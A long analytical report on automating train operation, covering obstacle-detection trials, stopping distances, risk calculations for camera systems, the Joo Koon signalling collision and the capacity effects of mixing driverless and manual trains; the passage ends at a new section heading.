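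In April 2026 WMATA's board endorsed a plan to run the Red Line without drivers. FOX 5 DC's *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains* puts the cost at $913 million. The plan includes platform doors and radio-based signalling (CBTC) along all 32 miles. WMATA chose the Red Line partly because it operates separately from the other lines, according to its *Endorsement of the Rail Modernization Vision and Red Line Project*. In July a WMATA (2026) board paper reported that outside experts supported aiming for the highest grade of automation and wanted a cost analysis of platform doors at all 27 stations.

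Under CBTC, a stray signal in a track circuit should no longer be able to hide a train, but the system will depend on trains measuring and reporting their positions correctly. The changeover is also risky, since running old and new signalling together has caused collisions elsewhere. The work will not finish before 2032, according to Washingtonian's *DC's Metro Wants to Install Platform Doors and Run Fully Automated Trains*, and it depends on federal money. The workers' union opposes it, and driverless service still needs safety certification.

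### What BART taught the planners of automated highways

In a 1994 study, Hickman tried to apply BART's experience to automated highways, on which cars would drive themselves. The US Federal Highway Administration paid for the study. Hickman reviewed the literature, interviewed people and made ten recommendations.

Hickman's study is most convincing when it argues that BART's troubles came mainly from poor oversight rather than poor technical choices. Until the late 1960s the public agency had only one engineer on its staff, a former consultant to the contractors he was supposed to oversee. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Assessment of Community Planning for Mass Transit* (1976) similarly found that BART's board could not properly evaluate its consultants' work. Hickman therefore advises appointing independent technical reviewers, bringing in safety engineers early, allowing enough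 time for testing and starting with a short stretch of road.

He also recommends planning for partial failures. After most onboard faults, a BART train had to stop and then continue at no more than 25 mph, often for a long way because there were few sidings, so one fault could delay much of the network. A car that broke down in an automated lane could have the same effect.

The study is weaker on detection. Hickman mentions the fatal collision with the maintenance vehicle but says little about why BART lost track of trains or how the one-station rule limited its service. None of the ten recommendations directly addresses vehicles the system cannot detect, although an automated highway would have to handle broken-down cars and cars without the right equipment. More testing time would help only if the tests reproduced the failures that matter, which Washington's routine check failed to do.

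Hickman also gives too little weight to who would own the vehicles. BART owned every train on its tracks and could call any of them into its workshops, whereas drivers would own the cars on an automated highway, and some would maintain them badly. Hickman expects equipment suppliers to take care of the onboard systems, but BART had trouble keeping even a single fleet in working order.

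## Detecting an obstacle in time to stop

Train protection keeps trains apart but cannot detect people, fallen trees or a car stuck on a level crossing. The car's rubber tyres don't connect the rails, so a track circuit still registers the section as empty. Radio-based signalling relies on position reports, which the car doesn't send. Unless separate equipment monitors the crossing, the protection system will let a train approach the car at full speed.

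On a well-signalled railway, most of the remaining deaths occur when trains hit people or road vehicles. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (Tagiew, German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, 2023) breaks down the deaths in EU railway accidents in 2021. Trains hitting people away from level crossings accounted for 64.5%, level crossing accidents for 34.3%, and all other accidents, including collisions between trains, for 1.2%. The figures exclude more than 2,000 suicides a year. A driverless train on an open line therefore needs its own way to detect people and cars and brake for them.

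### How far a train travels before it stops

A train covers some distance while its equipment reacts, and more while it brakes. The total stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2b)

where *v* is the speed, *t* the time between the obstacle coming into range and the brakes taking hold, and *b* the rate at which the train slows. At higher speeds the braking part soon dominates.

Braakman, Lammers and colleagues (2026) do this calculation in *D38.4*, a report on a driverless trial by Dutch Railways (NS). They assume a reaction time of 1 second and full braking at 1.1 metres per second squared. Their figures go up to 80 km/h. The last row of the table is an added calculation for the line speed of 125 km/h, using the same two values.

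| Speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6 m | 14 m | 20 m |
| 34 km/h | 9 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| 40 km/h | 11 m | 56 m | 68 m |
| 80 km/h | 22 m | 224 m | 247 m |
| 125 km/h (calculated) | 35 m | 548 m | 583 m |

These distances are close to the best case, since they are for a train braking at its full rate throughout. If wet leaves halved that rate, stopping from 125 km/h would take more than 1.1 km.

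### The trial between Hengelo and Enschede

From June to September 2025, NS ran a converted commuter train automatically on the 8 km of double track between Hengelo and Enschede, in the east of the Netherlands. The busy line carries regional, intercity, international and freight trains. The barriers at its three level crossings work independently of the signals, so a signal can be green even when something is standing on the crossing.

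The train completed 49 runs at GoA4 and covered about 392 km in 9 hours and 45 minutes. It carried no passengers because the trial was meant to test moving empty trains between platforms and yards. A safety driver, a supervisor and a test leader were on board throughout. All the runs took place in daylight and mostly in dry weather, with a few spells of light to moderate rain. The trial did not cover breakdowns or emergencies.

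The obstacle tests were separate and much slower. In a private yard at Amersfoort, staff measured how far away the equipment could consistently detect people and objects, mostly with the train standing still. The train's stereo camera detected people at up to 50 m, and other trains and buffer stops at up to 70 m. A second set of sensors, combining a laser scanner (LiDAR) with a long-range camera, detected people at up to 70 m and the other obstacles at up to 90 m. But the team used only the stereo camera when the train was moving, partly because it doubted the reliability of the laser set.

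In the yard at Enschede, the train then drove towards a mannequin in a reflective vest at least ten times, at about 20 km/h. It also approached buffer stops and other trains, and stopped at least 15 m short of them. The safety driver had to step in during the early tests. After some fixes, the system needed no more help with obstacles, and Braakman and colleagues report that it missed none.

A range of 50 m is enough to stop from 34 km/h, the limit *D38.4* gives for the system in good visibility. That limit leaves no margin, since the train would stop right at the person. By the same formula, keeping the 15 m gap as well would lower the limit to about 28 km/h.

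At 125 km/h, a train that detected someone 50 m ahead would cover 35 m before it began to brake and would hit the person at about 123 km/h. *D38.4* gives the top speed of the test runs as 125 km/h in some passages and 80 km/h in another, but even at 80 km/h the train would hit the person at about 75 km/h. So on the faster parts of the route, anyone on the track depended on the safety driver.

The trial showed that a driverless train on a working railway can find its position, follow a timetable, couple to another train and stop for obstacles in a yard. But 392 km is far too short a distance to show how often the system would fail to detect a person.

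### From the camera to the brakes

Detection starts with two lenses mounted side by side. A nearby object shifts more between the two pictures than a distant one, and software converts the shift into a distance. The Dutch team kept the distance error below 10% for objects within 100 m.

A neural network then marks every person, train, road vehicle and buffer stop it recognises in the picture. The team chose these four categories from what appeared in its recordings. The network was not trained to recognise fallen trees, rocks or cows, all of which can obstruct an open line.

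The software must next work out whether the object is in the way. A train can't steer around an obstacle, so the software has to predict where the rails go and measure how far the object is from them. The Dutch system sorts objects into three zones. If something is between the rails, or within half a metre of them, the software sets a new stopping point in front of it, much as a red signal would. If the object is farther out but within 1.5 m of the track, the train only slows down. The driving software receives these limits in the same form as ordinary signals and speed restrictions, so it didn't need to be changed. If an obstacle is within 15 m, or the camera system fails, a separate command applies the full service brake.

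The computers take at most just over 0.4 seconds to do all this. The team allowed a full second to cover delays in the camera, the network and the brakes.

Train protection can correct other driving errors, but not a failure to detect a pedestrian. The camera, the neural network and the software that links them to the brakes are therefore all critical to safety and must meet a higher standard than is usual for driving software.

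Each step can also produce false alarms. The Dutch train often slowed in stations for people standing near the platform edge but behind the safety line. On curves it sometimes treated a train on the next track as an obstacle, because a small error in predicting the route can make an object appear to be on the train's own track. The misses the team found came from a check of 600 stored images, where the network overlooked some distant objects and some in crowds or groups of parked vehicles. Those images came from the same test campaign as the 8,835 used for training, so the network might do worse elsewhere.

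Extending the range to several hundred metres takes more than a stronger lens. The long-range camera could pick out objects beyond 90 m, but too few laser points reached them to give their position. The laser's readings are 0.13 degrees apart, so its points are about 20 cm apart at 90 m and 1.3 m apart at 583 m, where an adult might reflect one or two points, or none.

### What a driver can do

Drivers usually can't stop a fast train in time either. Tagiew collected the available measurements of how far away people notice things on the track. In daylight, the median distance was 240 m for a person, 300 m for a car and 400 m for a person in a safety jacket. At night, all three fell below 60 m. A train needs 652 m to stop from 130 km/h, even if it brakes at 1 m/s² with no delay.

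The Dutch mannequin wore a reflective vest, so the fairest human detection distance to compare is 400 m, which is six to eight times the range of the Dutch sensors. The comparison is rough, because one number is a median and the other is a distance at which detection was consistent, but the gap in daylight is large. At night the gap might close or even reverse, since thermal cameras and laser scanners don't depend on daylight, but the Dutch team did not test that.

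A train driver who sees a car too late to stop can still reduce the harm. Tagiew assumes that someone in a stranded car can hear the horn from 350 m. If a train at 130 km/h brakes and sounds its horn at that distance, the person has about 11.5 seconds to get out, nearly two seconds more than if the train did not brake. The train then hits the car at about 88 km/h, which would probably still kill anyone inside but does less damage to the train.

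It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that a driverless train always stop in time. European approval rules instead allow a developer to show that the machine performs as well as a driver, or to calculate the risk directly and show that it is low enough. Tagiew gives limits for the direct calculation of 10⁻⁷ per hour for an accident that kills one person and 10⁻⁹ per hour for one that kills more. Comparing the machine with drivers is difficult because there isn't much good data on how drivers perform. A direct calculation has to account for how often obstacles appear on the particular line, and for its curves, speeds and weather.

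### Measuring misses and false alarms

Developers often report the percentage of obstacles that a system misses. Tagiew considers this the wrong measure for trains, because a car detected at 30 m doesn't count as missed even though the train will still hit it. He proposes plotting the distance at which the system has detected a chosen share of obstacles, say 95%, against the number of false alarms per hour. Making a system more sensitive increases both, so each system has a curve rather than a single score.

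For emergency braking, Tagiew takes a limit of 10⁻⁴ false alarms per hour from an earlier German project, which is one in 10,000 hours, or about 14 months of non-stop running. A camera like the Dutch one, at ten pictures a second, would take 360 million in that time. For the horn he suggests a looser limit of one false alarm in 100 hours, since sounding it needlessly annoys the neighbours but doesn't block the line.

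The braking limit is strict because many trains cannot release the emergency brake until they have stopped, and a stopped train holds up those behind it. Tagiew even calls avoiding false stops the primary goal and early detection the secondary one. Obstacles are so rare that nearly every picture shows an empty track, so even a tiny error rate would cause frequent pointless stops, and no railway would keep such a system switched on.

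The metric is still a proposal. Tagiew illustrates it with two imaginary systems and asks developers to send in real data. The Dutch results would not be enough to draw a curve, because *D38.4* gives detection ranges but not the share of obstacles the system had detected by each range. It also doesn't give an hourly rate of false alarms, and the system ran for under ten hours, which is too short to confirm a rate as low as 10⁻⁴.

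### A risk calculation for freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) calculate whether cameras could be safe enough for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h. They allow the system to report a clear track when there is an obstacle at most once in ten million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). This corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 3, on a scale where 4 is the strictest. They argue that this limit is justified because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train.

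Their design uses modules with two channels each. One channel relies on a neural network and the other on conventional image processing, with separate cameras and computers. If either channel reports an obstacle, so does the module, which means that a miss requires both to fail. In their worked example each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the two fail independently, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them, or one in 625. They assume that an obstacle or a badly degraded picture comes up twice a day, so the rate of dangerous misses is

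(2/24) × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour

This is more than 1,000 times too high. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its own inputs, but a single module fails either way.) They then combine three modules and have the train brake unless all three agree that the track is clear:

(2/24) × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

That is about 300 times better than the target, and Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that such a system could already be certified with cameras alone.

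Nearly all of this improvement comes from assuming that the channels fail independently. All six look at the same scene, and a person in dark clothes against dark ballast is hard for all of them to detect. If just one obstacle in 1,000 went undetected by all six, the rate would be about 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, roughly 800 times the limit, however well the channels did otherwise. To meet the limit, such shared failures would have to affect fewer than about one obstacle in 830,000.

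Gleirscher and colleagues address this problem. They expect the cameras to recognise fog or snow and stop the train, and they propose a statistical test of whether two channels rely on the same parts of a picture. But two channels can use different parts of a picture and still miss the same person. Ruling out a shared failure as rare as one in 830,000 would take a very large number of obstacle images.

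The calculation also counts an obstacle as either detected or missed regardless of distance, which Tagiew objects to. A channel that reliably detected people at 50 m would score well, though a freight train at 120 km/h could not stop within that distance. The design also reduces misses but increases false alarms, because any one of the six channels can stop the train. To keep the total within Tagiew's limit, each channel would have to average no more than about one false alarm in 60,000 hours. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the system.

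Gleirscher and colleagues say there is also a legal gap because existing European railway standards do not account for errors that remain in a neural network after training. They suggest using ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, instead.

### The German, Italian and Czech trials

Several other European projects have demonstrated driverless mainline trains since 2025. The table compares them with the Dutch trial.

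| Trial | Where the train ran | Human role | Response to obstacles | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 | Busy mainline and yards | Safety driver on board | Stopped for a mannequin, trains and buffer stops at about 20 km/h | Passengers, darkness, breakdowns |
| Germany, Siemens train, 2026 | Test centre | No driver | Braked automatically, at speeds up to 40 km/h | Passengers, level crossings |
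| Germany, Stuttgart train, 2026 | Suburban network | Driver at the controls | None; the equipment only recorded | Automatic driving and braking |
| Italy, 2026 | Test ring | Constant supervision | Supervised braking | Ordinary traffic |
| Czech Republic, 2025 | Rural branch line | Driver on board | Stopped for animals and a car, at speeds up to 60 km/h | Busy traffic, higher speeds |

#### Germany

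The German project, AutomatedTrain, received about €42.6 million from the federal government. Like the Dutch trial, it dealt with empty trains moving between yards and stations. The Siemens train ran without a driver from a siding to a platform at the Wegberg-Wildenrath test centre, according to *AutomatedTrain* (2026), a handbook from Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German rail digitalisation programme. A second train carried obstacle detection equipment on the public network around Stuttgart. The equipment ran in shadow mode, recording what it detected without controlling the train. A qualified driver drove because the train was not authorised to run there without one, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026).

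The engineers simplified the problem in several ways. An earlier article, Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), describes a limit of 40 km/h and a route without level crossings, where ETCS prevents collisions between trains. It also rules out machine learning for safety functions. The system reacts the same way to any object on the track, without trying to tell a person from a tree. This avoids the Dutch problem of missing categories and should make approval easier, but the train may stop for harmless things. To reduce these stops, the system uses a digital map to filter out fixed equipment such as masts. After a stop, a person in the control centre decides what to do next.

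The safety target is also lower, at SIL 1 for the sensors, which include radar, laser scanners, ultrasound and thermal cameras, according to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *State-of-the-art environment sensor technology* (2025). This is two levels below the freight proposal, and each level normally changes the allowed rate of dangerous failures by a factor of ten. SIL 1 may be enough for a slow, empty train away from crossings, but not for a passenger train at line speed.

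The partners presented the results on 8 September 2026 at a railway site in Berlin-Spandau, according to Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026). In Siemens' press release, *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel*, the company's head of rail infrastructure said the project showed that "fully automated driving in open rail systems is feasible". The evidence doesn't establish this, because the driverless runs took place on a test site and the runs on the open network had a driver. A follow-up project has the more modest aim of developing remote control for trains in depots, supported by AI-based obstacle detection, according to Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection* (2025).

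#### Italy

Hitachi Rail tested its system with the Italian state railway in February and March 2026, on the San Donato test ring in Bologna. According to Ferrovie.it's *A Bologna San Donato testata la marcia automatica dei treni* (2026), the ring is a single track 5,759 m long with no commercial traffic, and staff supervised the tests throughout. The train drove itself under ETCS, ran by remote control and braked for obstacles. Krechetov and Savenkova (2026) describe the sensors and the demonstration in *Hitachi Rail tests driverless operation on Blues tri-mode train in Italy*, but give no detection distances or error rates. The test shows that the parts work together, but it is weak evidence of how the system would perform on an open line, because the testers decided what would be on the track.

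#### Czech Republic

AŽD reports that during 3,000 km with passengers in 2025, the Czech railcar stopped for a herd of sheep, a hare, a doe and a car that ignored the stop signal at a crossing. These unplanned stops are better evidence of how it behaves on an open line than a stop for a mannequin in a yard. However, the company does not say how far away the train detected each obstacle or whether it missed any. Stopping for a hare is also questionable. It did no harm on a quiet branch line, but on a busy mainline it would count as a false alarm.

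The railcar ran at up to 60 km/h. With the Dutch values for reaction and braking, it would need about 143 m to stop, roughly twice the distance at which the Dutch laser sensors detected people. A driver was on board. According to Expats.cz's *Czechia's first driverless passenger train takes to the railways*, the train stopped on its first passenger run because the driver was explaining the system to reporters and forgot to press the button that confirms the driver is alert.

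#### Noticing a collision

Any of these systems will sometimes miss an obstacle, and a driverless train may then hit something without anyone noticing. In *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment*, Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues (2026) fitted a freight wagon with vibration sensors and ran it over 60 objects, including bones, roof tiles, wood and steel. A neural network distinguished these impacts from ordinary jolts, such as those at points, with a mean accuracy of 99.6%. Two simpler methods reached about 85% and 89%. But the wagon never went faster than 15 km/h, and the comparison included only 96 ordinary events. A train in service passes over far more points than that, so even an error rate of 0.4% could cause frequent false reports.

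### Sensors beside the track and slower trains

If a train can't detect obstacles far enough ahead, a railway can put sensors beside the track. Braakman and colleagues suggest this for curves and level crossings, and AŽD is testing a camera that monitors a crossing and warns the train. A fixed sensor can check a crossing long before the train has a clear view of it, as Rio Tinto's laser scanners do in Australia.

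A train travelling at 125 km/h has to receive the warning at least 583 m before the crossing, about 17 seconds away. The barriers have to close earlier so that the crossing can be confirmed clear by then, which makes road users wait longer. A car that breaks through afterwards is still in danger. Crossings account for only about a third of the deaths in Tagiew's figures. Most of the others are people hit elsewhere on the line, and protecting them would require sensors or fences along the whole route. Tagiew considers fencing open mainlines uneconomic.

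The Czech line gives some idea of the cost of adapting even a quiet route. Expats.cz reports that AŽD spent more than CZK 200 million on the line and the European Union contributed another CZK 120 million. The total is around CZK 13 million per kilometre, which presumably covers signalling and communications as well as sensors.

Running more slowly needs no new equipment. Braakman and colleagues suggest considering a limit of 30 km/h on the parts of the Dutch route where the train now runs faster. At that speed it could stop in about 40 m, which is within the camera's range in good visibility. But travelling 8 km without stops would take 16 minutes, compared with less than four at 125 km/h. Intercity and freight trains sharing the line would have to wait behind it.

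Running trains slowly adds almost no delay in yards, where the Dutch speed limit is already 20 km/h. Moving empty trains in and out of yards is therefore the most realistic first use of driverless operation on a mainline network, and the Dutch and German projects chose it.

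## Two kinds of train or signalling on one track

Even an empty train moving itself between a yard and a platform, as in the Dutch and German trials, has to share the track with human-driven trains. Most railways would also have to automate gradually because they can't replace every train and signal at once. For months or years they have mixed operation, with automated and human-driven trains, or old and new signalling, on the same track. This combination may be unsafe even if each system is safe on its own.

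Every safety case depends on conditions. A signalling system may be safe as long as it has the correct length of every train and position of every set of points. If another system supplies that information, or can change it, the safety case also depends on how that other system behaves, including when part of it has failed.

Testing the two systems separately misses failures caused by a combination of conditions in both. If each system has 20 abnormal conditions, engineers can test them separately in 40 tests, but pairing each condition in one system with each in the other takes 400, or 800 if the order matters. Real systems have many more conditions, and an accident may need three or four of them in a row.

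### The collision at Joo Koon

In 2017 Singapore was replacing the 30-year-old fixed-block signalling on its East-West Line with SelTrac, the CBTC system made by Thales. A 7.5 km extension with four stations opened that June using only the new system. The rest of the line still used the old one, so trains switched between the two systems at Pioneer station.

East of Pioneer, the new system ran in passive mode, tracking trains and collecting data without controlling them. Thales linked this passive part to the active part on the extension one or two days before the collision. Land Transport Guru's *CBTC Implementation Part 2*, a reconstruction that draws on the regulator's findings, says one day, while the same site's *Joo Koon Train Collision* says two.

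Officials described the protection around each train as a "bubble" that no other train may enter. Under the new system, a train normally keeps its bubble by exchanging radio messages with trackside equipment. If the messages stop, the system treats the train as an obstruction and puts a backup bubble around it.

On 15 November a six-car train left its depot at 5:38 am with a fault that cut off these messages. The backup bubble appeared, as it should have. Near Clementi station the train then crossed the only set of points that Thales had not fully modified to work with the new system's passive mode. The new system registered these points as permanently "moving". The passive software had no rule for that, so it failed to carry the bubble across them.

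This had no immediate effect because the old signalling controlled the trains there and still detected this one. The driver could see only the old system's instruments. The train went to the eastern end of the line and back, running for almost two hours and through 49 stations before anyone noticed a problem, as the opposition politician Giam pointed out in *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*.

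At Pioneer the new system took over and let the driver continue only by hand, at up to 18 km/h. He reported the fault, and the control room told him to empty the train at Joo Koon, the next station. According to Land Transport Guru, the active part of the system would have put a new bubble around the train, but it did not because Thales had linked it to the passive part.

Two temporary protections still kept the following train back. The first lasted until the faulty train finished its route into Joo Koon. The second took effect there, when the driver had to open the platform doors with a manual switch that closed the track to other trains. The following train, with 517 people on board, stopped 36 m behind, according to The Straits Times (2017). Officials had at first put the gap at 10.7 m.

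When the passengers had got off, the driver closed the platform doors so that his train could leave, and this reopened the track. The following train, which was in automatic mode, moved forward and hit the stationary train about ten seconds later at 16 km/h.

*Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) put the number of injured at 37, including four staff. All of them left hospital within a week. Because of the fault ahead, the new system had limited the following train to 18 km/h. At 50 km/h, it would have hit with nearly ten times the energy.

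#### The six-car train that counted as three

Officials gave a slightly different explanation on the evening of the collision. Earlier tests had shown that if the computers on a train lost contact with each other, the new system would register a six-car train as a three-car one. Thales had written protective software to deal with this, but the train lost that protection on the way, according to *Signal fault to blame for Joo Koon MRT collision* (Almenoar and Lim, 2017). A Land Transport Authority official told a press conference that the train behind had therefore "misjudged the distance", according to a report carried by the Malay Mail.

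In December, the regulator reported that the system could not locate a train accurately and had stopped protecting it. Land Transport Guru suggests that both accounts refer to the same fault, and that the protective software was the backup bubble. If so, Thales had found the original problem in testing and fixed it, but had not considered that a set of points could undo the fix.

### Why neither tests nor staff caught it

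The conditions had to occur in a specific order that Thales had not anticipated, according to Khaw's *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018). In later tests, Thales found that the new system would have kept the bubble in active mode. The faulty logic was only in passive mode and could do no harm until Thales connected the two parts.

Running a new system in the background is a sensible way to test it, and the German project tested its obstacle detection this way in Stuttgart. But this is safe only while nothing relies on the results. Once Thales had linked the two parts, an error in the passive part could affect moving trains.

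Experience elsewhere could not have revealed this problem either. The extension had run for about five months, and another Singapore line already used the new system throughout, but the link between the old and new signalling had existed for only a day or two. In 2019 the minister told Parliament that 86 metros used versions of the product, each custom-built for its line (Khaw, 2019, *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). The link is likely to be among the most custom-built parts, so a good record on other metros is weak evidence about it.

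Drivers and controllers had learned in training that at least one bubble would always remain under the active system. The control room therefore let the following train continue in automatic mode, as the Singapore motoring site Torque reported from Parliament. Its driver had an emergency stop button that worked in that mode. With the braking rate and one-second delay from the Dutch trial, a train at 16 km/h needs about 14 m to stop, a distance it covers in about three seconds at that speed. So the driver had roughly seven seconds to notice that the train was moving, realise that it shouldn't be, and press the button.

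That might have been enough for a driver who expected trouble, but this one had no reason to expect it, and Khaw concluded that he could not have reacted in time. In *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents*, the Land Transport Authority later attributed the collision to the software and not to the operator, SMRT.

### Separating the two systems

Thales modified the points the next day. It also began changing the software so that a bubble would cross any set of points, whatever their reported state. These measures dealt with the known fault, but there could have been others, so the government stopped trains from switching between the systems. From 20 November no trains ran between Joo Koon and Gul Circle, the next station on the extension, and passengers took a free bus instead.

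The authorities first expected this to last about a month, but it lasted until late May 2018, when weekday trials of the new system began on the rest of the line. To speed up the work, trains ran for shorter hours on some days and not at all on others. The first full Sunday closure required 350 buses. Thales set up a simulation centre in Singapore so engineers could test changes under local conditions before using them on the railway.

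By 2019 the whole line used the new system, and Khaw said that a similar incident would not recur. That is a reasonable claim about faults in switching between old and new signalling, but other software faults can remain after a whole line is converted. Two trains collided in Hong Kong in March 2019 on a line with the same Thales product, and Khaw understood that old and new signalling were not running together there.

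### Nuremberg's shared tracks

Mixed operation can also mean running driverless trains alongside trains with drivers. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, a manually driven train collided with a driverless one. Nuremberg, however, ran both kinds together for more than a year.

Nuremberg's U3, Germany's first driverless metro line, opened in June 2008. It shared 3.5 km of track under the city centre with the U2, whose trains still had drivers. Railway Technology describes Nuremberg's metro as the first in the world to run automatic and manually driven passenger trains on the same tracks.

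Siemens designed the train control system to handle both kinds of train. This probably avoided the main weakness in Singapore, where protection had to pass from one system to another during the journey.

Sharing the track with manual trains also meant that the stations had no platform doors, one of the main features of a closed line. Drivers could not reliably stop in line with the doors, and installing them would have disrupted the service. Siemens instead had to add detectors that stopped the trains and alerted the control centre, which had cameras throughout, if someone or something got onto the track at a station.

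#### A two-year delay

The operator, VAG, had wanted to open the first part of the U3 in time for the football World Cup in June 2006. *Germany's automated metro project delayed* (Baker, 2006) reports that Siemens announced in March 2006 that it needed another 12 to 15 months for development and testing, and calls mixed operation the project's hardest challenge. Railway Technology puts the total delay at two years and attributes it mainly to the train control system. Some of that delay would probably have occurred on a fully driverless line too, so it is unclear how much mixed operation added.

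#### The first months of service

The driverless trains made 67,750 runs between mid-June and the end of 2008. VAG's managing director reported that they were available 99% of the time and more reliable than the conventional trains (Müller, 2009, *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around*). Doors had faults, and controllers sometimes had to set routes by hand, but he mentioned no collisions. Every driverless train still had a member of staff on board, who could usually deal with a door problem before passengers noticed.

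Some of the U3's delays came from the manual trains on the U2. Müller wrote that two types of operation were "much harder to handle" than one. His admission is more credible because, as head of the operator, he had every reason to present the project favourably.

VAG had planned from the start to convert the U2 as well. From August 2008 it tested driverless trains there between 1 and 4 am, on up to five nights a week. Passengers first travelled on driverless U2 trains on 28 September 2009, when four of the line's eight trains ran automatically. Railway Gazette reported that VAG planned to convert the rest by 2 January 2010.

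### How many trains fit on a shared track

Mixed operation in Nuremberg was meant to be temporary largely because it limited how many trains could run. Railwaynews' *First Driverless Metro in Operation in Germany* (2008) gives Siemens' figures for the planned peak intervals between trains. Dividing 3,600 seconds by each interval gives the number of trains per hour.

| Operation | Planned interval | Trains per hour |
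|---|---|---|
| All manual | 200 seconds | 18 |
| Mixed | 150 seconds | 24 |
| All automatic | 100 seconds | 36 |

Full automation would add 18 trains an hour, but mixed operation would add only six, a third of the gain.

A simple model helps to explain why. Suppose a manual train has to stay 200 seconds behind the train in front, while an automatic one needs only 100. If a share *p* of the trains is automatic, the average interval is 200 − 100*p* seconds, and the number of trains per hour is

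N = 3,600 / (200 − 100*p*)

With half the trains automatic, this gives 24 trains an hour, the same as the planned figure. With 90% automatic, it gives about 33. Automating the first tenth of the trains adds about one train an hour, while automating the last tenth adds more than three. Siemens may have calculated its figure differently, but in any such model most of the benefit comes late in the conversion.

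Nuremberg's intervals may make automation look more valuable than it is, because 200 seconds is slow for a metro. Singapore's old signalling allowed trains with drivers on board to run every 120 seconds, or 30 an hour, and the new system was designed for 100 seconds, or 36 an hour. That is a gain of 20%, compared with 100% in Nuremberg. Singapore could not get that 20% while the two systems shared the line, because trains from the old section could reach the extension at most 30 times an hour.

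Nuremberg reached its target after converting both lines, according to the supplier. Siemens' *Nuremberg* (2013) reports trains running every 100 seconds, with 99% on time.

### Automatic driving on busy mainlines

Another problem on mainlines is that fast, stopping and freight trains share the track, whoever drives them. Suppose a stopping train averages 60 km/h over 30 km and the express behind it averages 100 km/h. The express takes 12 minutes less, so if it has nowhere to overtake, it must leave at least 12 minutes later. Automatic driving could cut a few seconds from the safety margin between them but would not remove the 12-minute gap.

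*Best practices report from mainline capacity assessment* (Aoun, Sehic and colleagues, 2026), from a European project, used computer simulations to compare manual and automatic driving on two busy mainlines. On the Dutch line, from Schiphol through Amsterdam Zuid and Almere to Lelystad, automation reduced the share of time the track was in use by 6 to 12 percentage points. A ten-point reduction frees six minutes in every hour, enough for about one more train. On the Swedish line, between Norrköping and Mjölby, the reduction was 1.2 to 10.7 points.

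Most of the Dutch gain was available at GoA2, with a driver in the cab. Trains saved an average of 1.97 seconds per kilometre at GoA2 and 2.26 at GoA4, or 2.93 at GoA4 with shorter station stops. Stopping trains gained the most because they brake more often, while freight trains gained only 0.12 to 0.14 seconds per kilometre. In Sweden, GoA2 reduced the average delay per train by 12 seconds according to the report's text and 21 according to its table.

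These gains depend heavily on the assumptions. The Dutch team assumed that automatic trains would brake harder, at 0.72 metres per second squared rather than 0.5, and would need 15 seconds less margin behind the train in front because they would not vary as human drivers do. Most of the reduction in track use came from the shorter margin, which was an input based on expert judgement rather than a result of the simulation. The team also kept the existing timetable, although a new one might use the extra capacity better.

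Aoun and colleagues use "mixed traffic" to mean trains of different speeds and types. They do not report results for automatic trains running among manual ones, although any mainline would have to go through that stage. If the shorter margin requires both trains in a pair to be automatic, and half of the trains are automatic and run in random order, only a quarter of the pairs could use it. Drivers who switch the system off would reduce that share further. Five of the seven drivers in a related trial accepted that automatic driving might have to become mandatory, at least in some areas, to justify the investment.

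#### When controllers and trains use different plans

That trial put 26 drivers, traffic controllers and network controllers in a simulator of the Dutch line. The controllers' workload was higher with automatic trains. Trust in automation among all participants fell from 17.5 to 15.9 out of 25, and the controllers did not find the system acceptable for real use.

Much of the trouble came from the timetable. When a train is late, Dutch traffic controllers usually change when they set its route and leave the planned times alone. But an automatic train drives to its planned times, so someone has to correct those times. In the trial, this task moved to the network controllers, who do not normally do it. Controllers also plan in minutes, while automatic trains work in seconds. Both ways of working make sense separately, but they use the same timetable differently. A similar but more serious mismatch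 led to the Joo Koon collision.

Software can resolve some of these conflicts. In another simulation, with 38 trains, a program removed an overlap of about 53 seconds between two trains by giving one of them an extra timing point. It could not remove a 108-second overlap between another pair, so it referred the problem to the controllers.

The trial's results are preliminary. The simulator had bugs, and none of the network controllers knew the area. Aoun and colleagues also judge that the system is not mature enough for real operation.

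### How much risk mixing adds and how much benefit it removes

Two metros are too few to estimate how much more often trains collide under mixed operation. But the extra risk at Joo Koon came from the points that worked properly with only one system, the link between the passive and active parts, and the station where one system took over from the other. Nuremberg probably had fewer such places because it used a single train control system. This suggests that the number of handovers between systems matters more than the number of automatic trains.

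An operator can therefore reduce the risk a good deal without ending mixed operation. It can use one protection system to track every train, and make that system keep a train protected whenever information is missing or makes no sense, as Thales did after the collision. It can also test each new link as carefully as a new signalling system, even if the parts it connects have run safely for months.

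The lost benefit is harder to avoid. In Nuremberg's plans, mixing automated and manual trains removed two-thirds of the capacity that automation was expected to add, and better software would not shorten the gaps that manual trains need. A metro can accept this for a year or two because it can then convert the whole line. A mainline also carries freight and other companies' trains, and converting a whole network costs so much that a quick changeover is unlikely. Mainline operators may therefore have to justify automation for many years on the smaller gains of mixed operation.

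## When automation fails and people take over

Even a fully automatic line sometimes runs in mixed operation, because someone usually has to drive a broken-down train by hand while automatic trains run around it. In this degraded mode, some of the normal protection may be missing, and the driver may not have driven a train for weeks.

### What still protects a train driven by hand

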